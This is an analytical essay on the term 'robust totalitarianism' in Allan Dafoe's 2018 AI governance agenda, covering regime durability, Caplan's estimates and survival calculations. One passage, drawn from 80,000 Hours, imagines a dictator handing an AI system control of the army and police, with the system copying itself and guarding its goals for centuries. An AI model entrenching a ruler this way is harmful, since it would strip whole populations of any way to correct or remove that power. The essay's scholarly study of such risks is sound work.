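# Robust totalitarianism in the 2018 Centre for the Governance of AI research agenda

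## What did the 2018 agenda say about totalitarianism?

*AI Governance*, by Allan Dafoe, is a research agenda on the politics of artificial intelligence. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a small group that was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, published it on 27 August 2018. Its 53 pages set out questions for scholars to take up before AI became much more capable. Near the beginning, Dafoe listed four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. The first was "robust totalitarianism", which he discussed in two sentences there and a few paragraphs later in the agenda. He never defined the term, but it roughly means total rule that new technology makes easier to establish and harder to end.

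Before working on AI, Dafoe had studied why great powers fight and what part reputation and honour play in war. At the start of 2018 he was an assistant professor of political science at Yale and a research associate of the Oxford institute. By May he was director of the Centre, which had almost a dozen members. In a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world ...*), he recalled that he used to end conversations about AI by reassuring friends that machines were still worse than people at the board game Go. Then in 2016 DeepMind unveiled its Go program, AlphaGo, and he got in touch with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford institute's best-known writer on the dangers of advanced AI.

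The agenda was meant to help start the field of AI governance. In an interview with the *Journal of International Affairs*, Dafoe described the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. He distinguished governance, which concerns the institutions around such systems, from AI safety, which deals with the technical side of building them.

Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme risks, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. He opened with six disclaimers, several of which bear on how to read the pages about totalitarianism. He cautioned that writing about extreme risks need not imply that they are probable. He also said that the document was not authoritative or close to comprehensive, that it covered topics outside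 his expertise, and that some of its sentences compressed a large body of thought. The Centre still presents Dafoe's *AI Governance* on its website as "an enumeration of the questions that could be pivotal". Its discussion of dictatorship consists almost entirely of conjectures, most of them qualified with "could" or "plausibly", and requests for research.

Dafoe sorted the questions into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. Work on the technical landscape, which covers what AI can do now, what it will be able to do and when, is like checking the price and strength of steel. AI politics corresponds to the city's developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may harm one another in getting them. AI ideal governance is like the master plan, the arrangements everyone would build if they could cooperate.

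The agenda discussed totalitarianism mainly in its second cluster, which asked whether AI-enabled surveillance, persuasion and robotics will make totalitarian systems "more capable and resilient". The cluster on the technical landscape asked whether particular technologies favour democracy or autocracy. The cluster on ideal governance named "totalitarian capture" and the tyranny of the majority as two opposite ways a governing body can fail, and listed the familiar protections of free elections, independent courts, divided powers, federalism and constitutional rights. This discussion covered world institutions as much as national ones. If the great powers ever handed control of AI to an international agency, someone would have to ensure that the agency did not become totalitarian itself.

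### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

Dafoe used both words without defining either. In the broad sense, an authoritarian regime, or dictatorship, is a government whose leaders cannot lose power through free and fair elections. The political scientist Juan Linz used "authoritarian" more narrowly. Linz and Stepan's *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* repeats his definition, in which an authoritarian regime allows a limited pluralism that is accountable to nobody, has no elaborate guiding ideology, and seldom mobilises the population. A leader or small group holds power within limits that are vague on paper but fairly predictable in practice. Such rulers mainly want their subjects to stay out of politics.

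Totalitarian rulers want a good deal more. The term comes from Fascist Italy, where Mussolini used it with approval, and Western political scientists took it up in the 1950s to cover fascist and communist regimes together. The most widely used definition comes from Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski. In the second edition of their book, Friedrich and Brzezinski's *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1965), they described a syndrome of six connected traits:

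- an elaborate ideology that covers the whole of life
- a single mass party, typically under one man
- terror, physical or psychological, by the party or a secret police
- near-complete control of mass communication, which modern technology makes possible
- similar control of all weapons of combat
- central direction of the economy

The French philosopher Raymond Aron, who lectured on the subject at the Sorbonne in 1957 and 1958, gave a similar list but made ideology more central. In his account, one party monopolises politics and makes its doctrine the official truth of the state. To impose that truth, the state keeps a monopoly on both force and persuasion. It also controls economic and professional activities and subjects them to the doctrine, so an error at work becomes an ideological fault and may lead to police action.

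In practice, totalitarian regimes differ from authoritarian ones in how much of life they control. A regime that bans opposition parties and censors newspapers is authoritarian. If it also decides which theories biologists may teach and which youth league their children must join, it is totalitarian, or trying to be.

Technology was part of the concept of totalitarianism from the start. Brooker notes in *Non-Democratic Regimes* that Friedrich and Brzezinski saw a technological dimension in four of their six traits. In *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship* (1969), they called this form of rule, in a sense, the adaptation of autocracy to twentieth-century industrial society. Dafoe did not cite them, but his worry follows similar reasoning. Radio and newspapers gave the parties of the 1930s a reach that older autocrats had lacked, and sensors and software might extend it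 further.

Dafoe's tools correspond to only three of the six traits: the police, the control of communication and the control of weapons. He did not discuss ideology, a mass party or the use of a centrally directed economy as an instrument of rule. Most of what he described would serve an ordinary dictator as well as a totalitarian one, and in the detailed passages he wrote of "authoritarian systems" and "a dictator".

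It is also unclear whether any regime has ever achieved totalitarian rule in the full sense. Brooker summarises research on Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, which found that control over society was far from total, especially control over "hearts and minds". Local Nazi leaders could make their neighbours attend meetings and feign enthusiasm, but both sides largely treated this as a charade. By the 1970s most specialists on communist countries had moved on to other concepts. There is therefore no clear historical example of what Dafoe feared. But if the tools he feared worked, lie detection and constant observation could help a regime discover what people think behind a public show of loyalty, which the old regimes struggled to control.

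### The first of four risks

Before presenting the four risks, Dafoe asked readers to suppose that, in a year's time, a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push of six to 24 months would probably give it superhuman capabilities in "strategic domains". His examples include lie detection, the mapping and manipulation of social networks, and persuasion. The next page describes some of these capabilities as tools that rulers could use.

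The 44-word entry on totalitarianism begins with a list of tools: lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and physical sensors together with digital footprints. Lie detection here means software that judges from a person's face, voice or other signals whether the person is sincere. Dafoe did not define "social manipulation", but his later pages suggest he meant persuasion aimed at individuals and the use of maps of who knows whom to find and break up groups. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. Physical sensors include cameras, and digital footprints are the traces people leave when they search the web, send email or carry a phone.

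The second sentence is a prediction that power and control could move sharply away from publics and towards elites, and "especially leaders". The last phrase adds a separate claim, that leaders could gain power over the elite as well. If power moved only from the public to an elite, the result might be an oligarchy, in which generals, officials and owners of capital still watch one another and can remove the leader. A stronger leader would weaken that check, so the elite would have reason to worry too.

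The list does not explain why leaders would gain most. Dafoe gave part of an explanation 29 pages later, where he remarked that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress without the consent of officers and soldiers. Elsewhere he described the winners differently, as "elites, corporations, and governments" at the opening of section 4 and as "states" a little further on. The agenda leaves open which of them would gain power, and a head of government, a technology company and a state bureaucracy would do very different things with it.

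The sentence ends by warning that democracies would become vulnerable to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". So the danger in the headline passage is mainly that free countries lose their freedom. Other parts of the document discuss existing dictatorships becoming more entrenched.

The second of the agenda's four risks is war between great powers, possibly nuclear, because AI could give a state a reason to strike before a rival pulls ahead or could make a crisis move too fast for people to manage. The third is that someone builds broadly superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values, causing extinction or some other permanent loss. The fourth is a slow erosion of values through competition, in which everyone must keep giving up what they ultimately care about to hold on to power and wealth.

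Dafoe was fairly hopeful about all four. With the right institutions, he thought, the world could radically reduce these risks and plausibly eliminate them.

In a footnote to the list, Dafoe thanks Daniel Dewey for suggesting "this clear statement of the risks", so the formulation is not wholly Dafoe's own. Dewey had earlier drawn up a set of AI research priorities with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The footnote mark comes at the end of the fourth entry and might refer to that entry alone, though the plural "risks" suggests the whole list.

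Dafoe deliberately declined to give strong advice about priorities, so robust totalitarianism's first place should not be read as a ranking. His overview singled out only international security as potentially the most important topic.

### Section 4.1, "Forms of Government"

The fuller discussion is a little over two pages long. Dafoe started from the premise that a government's character, including whether it answers to voters and debates its laws in public, depends on many factors. He identified six that he thought advanced AI would plausibly change.

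- **Control over wealth and economic assets.** This gets two sentences, which amount to a note that a large literature on inequality and government exists and that someone should review it. The next section, 4.2, has more, including the falling labour share, the part of national income paid to workers.
- **Surveillance.** Dafoe thought it plausible that passive, everyday contact with digital systems would soon yield enough information about a person's behaviour, intentions and acquaintances to shift power towards whoever can use it. He expected governments to benefit, and authoritarian systems with them.
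- **Repression and persuasion.** He counted these as two factors but gave them a single paragraph of four sentences. Profiling, network maps, lie detection, persuasion at scale and cheap autonomous weapons could together let a willing state watch and disrupt any group that works against it.
- **Personal advisers.** Software might help citizens take part in politics with better information and less effort. He guessed that this would need AI close to general intelligence and so would arrive late.
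- **Collective action.** Other software might help scattered people find one another and coordinate. His example is an American voter who promises to back a third-party candidate if 40% of the remaining voters agree to do the same.

The last two favour citizens, and he also saw protective uses for surveillance, so the section does not simply predict dictatorship. But he expected the tools that help rulers to arrive soon, while the personal adviser would require a much more capable kind of AI.

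He then gave three reasons why forms of government matter to people concerned with extreme stakes. Trends inside countries affect the long-run prospects of democracy and other types of regime. They may also change the character of the main actors in AI, such as the Chinese and US governments. Finally, they help determine what kinds of global institution are feasible.

The second and third of these consider the type of regime for its effect on how Beijing and Washington will handle AI and what they could agree to build together. Only the first mentions totalitarianism as a lasting disaster in its own right, in half a sentence about "trends", which is little support for including it in a list of four catastrophes. Dafoe seems to have taken for granted that totalitarian rule is bad, which was reasonable with his readers, but he also didn't explain why it would be catastrophic on the scale of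 nuclear war. That would require an argument about how long such rule would last.

Just before section 4.1, Dafoe wrote that the questions in section 4 are "generally less relevant to short timelines". His example of a short timeline is artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason broadly across domains) within ten years, or by August 2028 if counted from publication.

He did not explain the remark, but a likely reason is that regimes usually change slowly. Narrower tools have time to reshape governments if general intelligence is decades away. If it is close, who builds it and whether it is safe will matter more than a gradual shift of power inside countries. This fits his comment, a page earlier, that politics could turn catastrophic well before AI reaches human level, for instance by promoting "oppressive totalitarianism". It also fits a survey he reported, in which the median AI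 researcher gave about a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at all tasks within a decade and about 25% within two. On those figures, the slower case was much more likely.

It fits the document's opening scenario less well. In that scenario, a laboratory may develop superhuman lie detection within about three years of writing, and a government that suddenly acquired such a tool might not need decades to use it.

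### From "surveillance and control" to "totalitarianism"

The agenda's cover dates the first draft to July 2017, and Dafoe presented versions of the material in public over the following year. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at the machine learning conference NIPS in December 2017, he showed a slide of six "extreme challenges from near-term AI". The third was "Surveillance and Control", under which he listed mass surveillance, intimate profiling, tailored persuasion, and repression with lethal autonomous weapons. His closing outline of the field included a research topic called "Authoritarian Control".

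Allan Dafoe gave a talk at Stanford on 25 January 2018 titled *Governing the AI Revolution*. Its abstract lists "reinforced authoritarianism" fourth among six challenges.

In the podcast, published on 18 May, he again used the phrase "surveillance and control", this time third in a list of four. He described to Wiblin and Harris a system that tracks the public, picks out individuals who might obstruct some political objective, and persuades them with tailored messages. He added "robotic repression", since many authoritarian governments had fallen when the army would not fire on citizens. He probably recorded the podcast before the Stanford lecture, because he referred in it to "2017 AI" and to his recent talk at a conference in London. The phrases therefore did not each replace the one before.

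The word "totalitarianism" appears in none of the three but throughout the August text. The clearest evidence that the change was deliberate is in the agenda's abstract, where Dafoe reused a sentence from the Stanford abstract almost whole. He kept labour displacement, inequality, an oligopolistic world market and shifts in national power in the same order but changed "reinforced authoritarianism" to "reinforced totalitarianism".

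The risks listed alongside this danger also changed. Mass labour displacement came first in all three earlier lists, but it is missing from the four catastrophic risks of August, where totalitarianism comes first. This is partly because the lists differed in scope. The slides and the podcast dealt with what existing or near-term AI could do, and in the podcast he insisted that the danger needed no further scientific progress, only more data, sensors and computing power. The August list concerns "advanced AI", which he defined as systems substantially more capable than those of 2018, so a stronger word for the outcome is fitting.

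Even so, the agenda does not use the new vocabulary consistently. In section 4.1, surveillance still reinforces "authoritarian systems", and in an earlier passage, new tools of repression empower "authoritarian governments". The adjective for totalitarianism also changes, from "reinforced" in the abstract to "robust" six pages later. The later passage is the only place where the agenda uses "robust totalitarianism", the phrase that others took up from it.

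## What did "robust" mean?

Leaving aside the titles of works he cited, Dafoe used the word "robust" seven times. Five of these uses are unrelated to dictatorship: robust monitoring of international agreements, robust trends in computing, robust predictions about technology races, a conclusion about such races that might or might not be robust, and a robust model of AI governance. In these, the word has its usual academic meaning of still holding when conditions change. The other two concern totalitarianism. The first is in the name of the risk, "robust totalitarianism", where the word describes the totalitarianism itself. The second comes 40 pages later, in the passage on an international agency for AI, where the word describes the safeguard: Dafoe asked how to build a government that is "robust against sliding into totalitarianism".

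His other names for the danger narrow it down only a little. "Reinforced totalitarianism", in the abstract, suggests strengthening something that already exists. "Global tyranny", which appears in a list of dangers from superintelligence (AI that is vastly better than people at all important tasks) and from advanced AI in general, describes reach, and such a tyranny could still collapse within ten years. "Totalitarian capture" describes how such rulers come to power. It appears in a passage about institutions that should be "resilient to drift and hijacking", so there too resilience is a property of the protection against totalitarianism.

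Dafoe came closest to defining "robust" when he asked in his overview whether AI will make totalitarian systems "more capable and resilient". A more capable regime can do more to its subjects and its enemies, while a more resilient one recovers from shocks that would once have ended it.

Dafoe used words like "permanent" about the risk from AI systems with the wrong aims, but not about totalitarianism. He feared that these AI systems could cause extinction or "other permanent loss in value", and he warned that schemes to control them could fail irreversibly.

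### Three possible meanings

The best-supported reading of "robust" is that AI makes totalitarian regimes harder to overthrow. "More capable and resilient" means roughly that, and both "reinforced" and the tools on Dafoe's list fit it. This claim is comparative, in that a regime that would have lasted 20 years might last 40 with AI.

"Robust" might also mean that totalitarianism is harder for democracies to avoid. That would be an odd use of the word, since a regime that arises easily need not be hard to remove. But the second sentence of the headline entry, which warns about democracies, is largely about this danger, and the passages on robust government and totalitarian capture also concern it. The warning ends with the word "consolidation", which connects the two readings because consolidation is the stage at which a new regime stops being easy to reverse.

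Finally, "robust" could mean that the regime never ends. Dafoe never states this in the agenda, and the support for this reading is circumstantial. He listed totalitarianism alongside extinction, wrote for people who prioritized extreme stakes, and justified the topic partly by "long-term trends in regime-type".

Totalitarianism is clearly comparable to extinction only if it is permanent. Many of Dafoe's readers think extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most people, because it leaves nobody to recover and prevents all later generations. A country can recover from 70 years of tyranny, but permanent tyranny would remove that chance. It would also have to cover most of humanity, because a permanent dictatorship in one middling country would be terrible for the people in it but would leave the rest of the world's future open.

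Dafoe called his four risks "catastrophic", a word that doesn't require permanent damage to civilization. One of them, great-power war, might kill tens of millions of people without doing such damage. Twentieth-century totalitarian regimes killed on that scale. So if AI only makes regimes like these harder to overthrow, that is enough to justify including them, though not to make them as serious a risk as extinction.

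### Decades, centuries and for ever

The gap between "harder to overthrow" and "permanent" is bigger than it sounds, and it can be calculated. Suppose a regime has the same chance *p* of breaking down every year. Breakdown means the end of the system of rule, so a coup that only replaces the ruler does not count. The regime survives to year *t* with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*. Its half-life, the point at which it is as likely as not to have fallen, is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 0.69/*p* when *p* is small.

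If a regime has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its half-life is about 13.5 years. At 1% the half-life is 69 years, which is how long the Soviet Union existed, and at 0.1% it is 693 years. These rates are invented to show how the half-life changes with the yearly chance of collapse.

Cutting a regime's yearly risk of falling from 5% to 0.1% would make it robust by any ordinary standard. But at 0.1% a year, a regime has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. No constant risk, however small, makes a regime permanent. To have any chance of lasting forever, a regime needs its yearly risk to keep shrinking, fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite total. A regime that starts at 5% and halves its risk every ten years has about a 36% chance of never falling, and nearly all the danger comes in its first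 three decades. So anyone who claims that AI could make a regime permanent needs to describe a process that keeps lowering the regime's risk, not just list useful tools.

It also matters which dangers the tools remove. The invented 5% might consist of 3% from insiders (the officials, officers and allies whose support a ruler needs), 1% from popular uprisings and 1% from everything else, such as foreign invasion.

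| Dangers the ruler eliminates | Yearly chance of breakdown that remains | Half-life | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% |
| Uprisings | 4% | 17 years | 1.7% |
| Insiders | 2% | 34 years | 13% |
| Uprisings and insiders | 1% | 69 years | 37% |

On these numbers, a technology that ended uprisings would add only about three and a half years to the half-life. The largest remaining danger limits the half-life. If the annual risk from insiders stays at 3%, the half-life cannot exceed 23 years, even with every other threat gone.

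The calculation assumes a constant risk, which is surely wrong. A regime may be most fragile when it is new, or in the months after its ruler dies. Suppose succession is the only danger, each ruler lasts 30 years, and the regime has an even chance of surviving each handover. If rulers instead lasted 120 years, the regime's half-life would quadruple, even though handovers would be no safer. Historical averages can also mislead. If some regimes are less stable than others, the less stable ones fall first, so regimes will appear to grow safer with age even if none of them does.

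It also assumes that the causes are independent. An uprising can give generals a reason, or an excuse, to abandon a ruler. If one of the three percentage points of insider risk comes from uprisings, ending them removes two points in total, and the half-life rises to 23 years instead of 17. But surveillance could also increase insider risk, because whoever operates the system gains a means of blackmailing or replacing rivals. If this raises insider risk from 3% to 4%, it cancels the benefit of ending uprisings.

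### How political scientists used the words

Political scientists, Dafoe's own colleagues by discipline, already used both "robust" and "resilient" to describe authoritarian regimes. In "The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East" (2004), Eva Bellin asked why so few countries in the region had become democracies. She argued that the region differed from others because its armies, police and intelligence services had both the will and the means to crush democratic movements. Oil money, foreign support and personal ties between rulers and officers helped to sustain these forces, and few people were mobilising against them. Poverty and weak civic organisations could not fully explain the lack of democracy, she argued, since countries elsewhere had democratised despite the same problems.

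In "Authoritarian Resilience" (2003), Andrew Nathan credited better institutions for the survival of China's Communist Party, which many observers had expected to fall after it crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Succession had come to follow rules more closely and promotion to depend more on merit, government bodies had become more specialised, and citizens had gained some official ways to take part in politics and to complain.

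Bellin and Nathan were both explaining survival over a few decades, and neither suggested that the regimes would last for ever. In early 2011, seven years after Bellin's article, protests drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and she published a reconsideration in 2012. Egypt was back under military rule by 2013, which shows that the fall of a leader is poor evidence that the regime has fallen. China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit in March 2018, five months before Dafoe's agenda came out. This weakened the orderly succession that Nathan had praised, but the party remained in power.

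If Dafoe used "robust" as his colleagues did, he meant totalitarian regimes that are as durable as the longer-lasting authoritarian ones. That is a modest claim by the standards of people who worry about extinction, but such regimes would still be more durable than the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century.

### Caplan on why totalitarianism ended

The economist Bryan Caplan had directly addressed the question of permanence ten years before the agenda, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Dafoe cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI from that book, but not Caplan's. Caplan began by observing that authoritarian rule has lasted well through history, while the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asked whether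 totalitarianism's short duration was "inherent or accidental", as he had in a preview of the chapter on the blog Econlib (2005). He reasoned that totalitarianism probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk if it is bound to be short-lived, but that it is one of the most important risks to prevent if the world was merely lucky.

Caplan concluded that totalitarianism could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler's generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao held power until they died. Communist regimes were very secure while they were starving millions of people, so Caplan rejected the idea that totalitarian systems ended because they did not work.

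In Caplan's account, the weak point was succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. The Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. His moderate reforms snowballed, and the Soviet Union dissolved six years later. Caplan thought it could have survived if the Politburo had considered only hard-liners.

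In China the party kept power, but its rule stopped being totalitarian. Caplan counted this as the end of totalitarianism, whereas a political scientist who dates regimes by the ruling party would see one unbroken regime since 1949. "Robust totalitarianism" therefore requires more than a party that stays in power. Each generation of leaders must also remain willing to accept the drawbacks of total control.

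Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes softened because free countries existed alongside them. Senior officials, including future leaders, were the most likely to see the outside world, and they lost faith in their own system when they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could seal itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it would then stop learning from abroad, and might fall so far behind that a rival could remove it at little risk.

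There is little historical evidence for this. Caplan himself treated the collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one data point, because the events were so connected. North Korea is also an awkward case. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, while South Korea grew rich next door. The regime's survival does not refute Caplan, who allowed that isolation might work for a few generations. But nuclear weapons have made North Korea dangerous to attack however poor it is, which weakens his reason for expecting its neighbours to win in the end.

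Caplan also doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin had kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Such regimes needed to find secret sceptics inside the party who might one day lead it. He suggested that brain scans could screen them out, and also considered drugs that make people docile, genetic selection, and medicine that keeps the leader alive. If he is right, lie detection matters much more to making totalitarianism last than the cameras and digital footprints that Dafoe listed beside it. But a lie detector can reveal only what someone already believes, and a candidate who passes the test sincerely may change his mind in office. Caplan noted that Gorbachev's full intentions remain unclear.

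Caplan's greatest fear was world government. With no free country left, officials would have nothing better to compare their own system with, and the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. He thought a world divided among a few totalitarian powers, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, perhaps to deal with environmental or other global dangers, but feared it might later become totalitarian. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that one country might instead use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough to other countries before that could happen.

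Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5%. He also gave estimates for particular cases:

- 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents remain free to decide how to use it
- 10% if the same technology comes with extensive government regulation
- 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall
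- 25% if the number of countries falls to one

The number of countries changes his answer by a factor of 250, while control of genetic screening changes it by a factor of about three, so his estimate depends mostly on his judgement about world government. The regime would also have to be extraordinarily durable, with a yearly chance of breakdown averaging about 0.07% to have even odds of lasting a thousand years.

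He did not claim that the figure was precise. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario, and that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause.

Caplan's chapter also describes how a short-lived totalitarian regime might do lasting damage. People in such regimes are afraid to pass on bad news, and he gave the example of Stalin ignoring overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A government like that could mishandle a dangerous technology and cause a disaster that lasts longer than the regime. Caplan thought the effect was real but warned against exaggerating it, since these regimes also deal well with some of the threats they take seriously. The argument would link the "harder to overthrow" reading to extinction, though indirectly.

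### "Stable totalitarianism"

Caplan called the lasting form "stable totalitarianism", and the careers charity 80,000 Hours took up the term. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* first describes this as a regime that lasts many millennia or for ever, and later as one that lasts "centuries or millennia". A regime with a half-life of 693 years would easily meet the second description but probably fail the first.

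The page claims that technology may help rulers overcome what has ended totalitarian regimes before, and quotes Dafoe's entry on robust totalitarianism in full in a note to that claim. It treats his "robust" as a step towards its own "stable", which goes beyond what he wrote. It also gives an argument that his entry lacks. For totalitarianism to ruin the whole future, it argues, a regime must emerge, dominate at least a large part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. Foreign rivals, resistance at home and succession have always prevented this. A large lead in AI might let a regime overcome its rivals, and surveillance and autonomous weapons might let it suppress resistance.

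80,000 Hours suggests a way to handle succession that Caplan did not consider. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with orders to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. The system could copy itself, move to new hardware as the old wore out, and use error-correcting software to keep its goals from drifting. Unlike an heir or a committee, it would not come to doubt those goals after seeing that another country was richer.

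Permanence requires this kind of process, because it could remove the risk that returns with every new ruler. But it depends on building an AI system that does what its maker intended and keeps doing so for centuries. Dafoe's third risk is that nobody manages to build even one such system, so a dictator who tried and failed would cause that catastrophe instead.

An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours page referred readers to a chapter of *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, because in both cases humanity permanently loses its long-term potential. One kind he describes is a dystopia that a small group enforces on everyone else. His argument supplies the reasoning that Dafoe left out, and it holds only if recovery is impossible.

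The 80,000 Hours page puts the risk over roughly the next century at about 0.3%, multiplying a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible by a 25% chance that someone tries and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan's much higher figure of 5% covers a thousand years in which such a regime might appear. If the 0.3% chance were the same in each of ten centuries, it would add up to about 3%, which is close to his estimate. This agreement means little, since both figures are guesses and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about all three of its inputs.

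### Dafoe's later wording

Dafoe returned to the subject in 2022, in the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He again described four groups of risk, but he now titled the first "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism". It begins with the falling labour share and the effect of AI-filtered communication on liberal societies. Totalitarianism comes last, in one sentence, where he wrote that it "could be made more robust" by surveillance, social manipulation, lie detection and autonomous weapons.

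Adding "more" in 2022 made robustness a matter of degree, implying that totalitarianism is already somewhat robust and that AI could make it more so. This supports the reading "harder to overthrow" and makes it less likely that Dafoe meant "permanent", at least by then. In 2018 he had followed the sentence on robust totalitarianism with a warning that democracies could fall to it. The 2022 paragraph has no such warning, though it does say that shocks to the social order could give rise to "radical alternatives". Dafoe did write of "lock-in" in the 2022 chapter, but he meant that competition between states, firms or AI systems might entrench impoverished values. As in 2018, he used the language of permanence only for a risk other than robust totalitarianism.

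This time he cited Caplan, acknowledging that any political remedy for rivalry between the great powers risks too much centralisation and, at the extreme, global totalitarianism. But he gave the point one sentence, in a chapter arguing that strong global institutions may ultimately be necessary to escape the worst risks of that rivalry. Caplan, by contrast, had warned that uniting the world against such dangers might be the greater threat. If Caplan is right that free rivals wear totalitarianism down, an agency strong enough to stop an AI race could also remove the main check on a permanent tyranny.

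## What evidence about dictatorships did the agenda use, and what did it leave out?

By August 2018, political scientists had compiled large datasets on how dictators lose power and how long their regimes last. None of the 118 footnotes in Dafoe's agenda cites this work or any other research on why dictatorships survive or fall.

### What the footnotes contain

Dafoe gave no source for his entry on robust totalitarianism. For the risk from misaligned AI, he referred readers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's chapter and a syllabus on existential risk. The entry on great-power war has no footnote either, but two pages later he cited three works on nuclear weapons. He never cited comparable works on totalitarianism, even when he wrote on that later page that AI could provide new tools of "state repression and control".

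Section 4.1, Dafoe's main discussion of the subject, has two footnotes. One lists four pieces on cryptography by Andrew Trask, Ben Garfinkel and Awa Sun Yin, and describes how police might analyse encrypted data for evidence of crime without decrypting it. In the other, at the end of the passage on AI advisers, Dafoe thanks the researcher Carl Shulman "for the above". The only reading he recommends in his pages on forms of government is therefore about protecting privacy.

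On inequality, he mentioned an "extensive and active literature" but named none of it, and referred readers to section 4.2. That section cites many works, mostly by economists on automation and jobs. Its last footnote, number 93, describes three studies of voters. Thewissen and Rueda found that people in 17 European countries whose jobs were easier to automate supported redistribution more. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig linked automation to support for nationalist and radical-right parties in 15 European democracies, and Frey, Chen and Berger linked it to votes for Donald Trump in 2016. These studies are relevant to how a democracy might come under strain, but they don't cover what happens once a dictator is in charge.

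The agenda's one historical claim about dictators is that their need for the consent of soldiers and officers has been a check on them. This claim appears in the paragraph on repression, which cites no sources. Dafoe also asked what scholars know about building a government that won't slide into totalitarianism, and referred the reader to section 4.1. That section cites no work on the question, and neither does section 8, where he listed elections, independent courts and the other usual protections without footnotes.

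Dafoe did cite two reports from earlier in 2018 that were more relevant, but he did not connect either to totalitarianism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and many others, including Dafoe, warned in its section on political security about automated surveillance and persuasion, especially in authoritarian states. Dafoe cited it on whether AI favours attack or defence, and as reading on near-term security. He cited Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* as an overview of Chinese AI.

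The agenda does draw on political science. Dafoe cited work on nuclear accidents, arms control and norms for cyberspace, and his opening footnote thanks Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager, who all study international relations, as he did. It has a gap in comparative politics, the branch that studies how governments differ and change. AI safety, by contrast, gets 31 footnotes in nine pages.

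### The case for leaving it out

Dafoe could fairly reply that an agenda is meant to pose questions. He had warned that some topics would get less detail than their importance deserved, and he invited experts to write short reviews of the neglected ones. He asked that the trends in repression and persuasion be "mapped, understood", which suggests he didn't think they were already understood. In section 8 he listed comparative politics among the fields to learn from, and urged his colleagues to recruit its scholars "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". The document was version 1.0 and gave an email address for suggesting references.

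This is a good but incomplete defence of a thin reference list. The preface advises readers who want more detail to "follow the references in a given section", and on its web page for Dafoe's agenda, the Centre promises references to relevant published articles. But the references in section 4.1 lead to work on encryption rather than dictatorships. In section 8, Dafoe also wanted political scientists' help mainly with designing good institutions, and he did not mention that some of them had spent their careers studying dictatorships.

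In the headline entry, Dafoe predicts who will gain power and who will lose it. If the existing research would have changed that prediction, or the questions he asked about it, leaving that research out weakened the agenda.

His invitation had little effect at first. In the early 2020s, effective altruists who wrote about robust totalitarianism still knew of no detailed analysis of how AI would affect it.

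### How long dictatorships last

The most useful dataset for a claim about durability was published four years before the agenda. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. For each regime that fell, it records the date, how it fell, roughly how many people died, and whether a democracy or another autocracy followed.

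They defined a regime by its rules, including the unwritten ones, about which group leaders come from and who influences policy. This lets them distinguish the fall of a ruler from the fall of a regime. Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, the monarchy and then clerical rule, and each had two leaders in the period they studied. Bolivia had three regimes between 1964 and 1979, although current or former military officers led all of them. The first, a populist alliance of soldiers and civilians, gave way in 1969 to a junta of senior commanders, and then in 1971 to the personal rule of Hugo Banzer.

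Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies led to a change of regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. The average leader held power for about seven years, half as long as the average regime.

The median regime lasted 14 years, which is what a constant risk of just under 5% a year would produce. But the failure rate varied widely by type of regime. Military regimes, in which senior officers constrain one another, failed at a rate of about 13% a year. Monarchies failed at about 2%, which would give them a half-life of 34 years. Some dictatorships were thus already several times more robust than others, and lie detectors, one of the tools on Dafoe's list, don't explain the survival of the Gulf monarchies. How a regime divides power among its leading figures seems to matter a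 great deal, and the list leaves this out.

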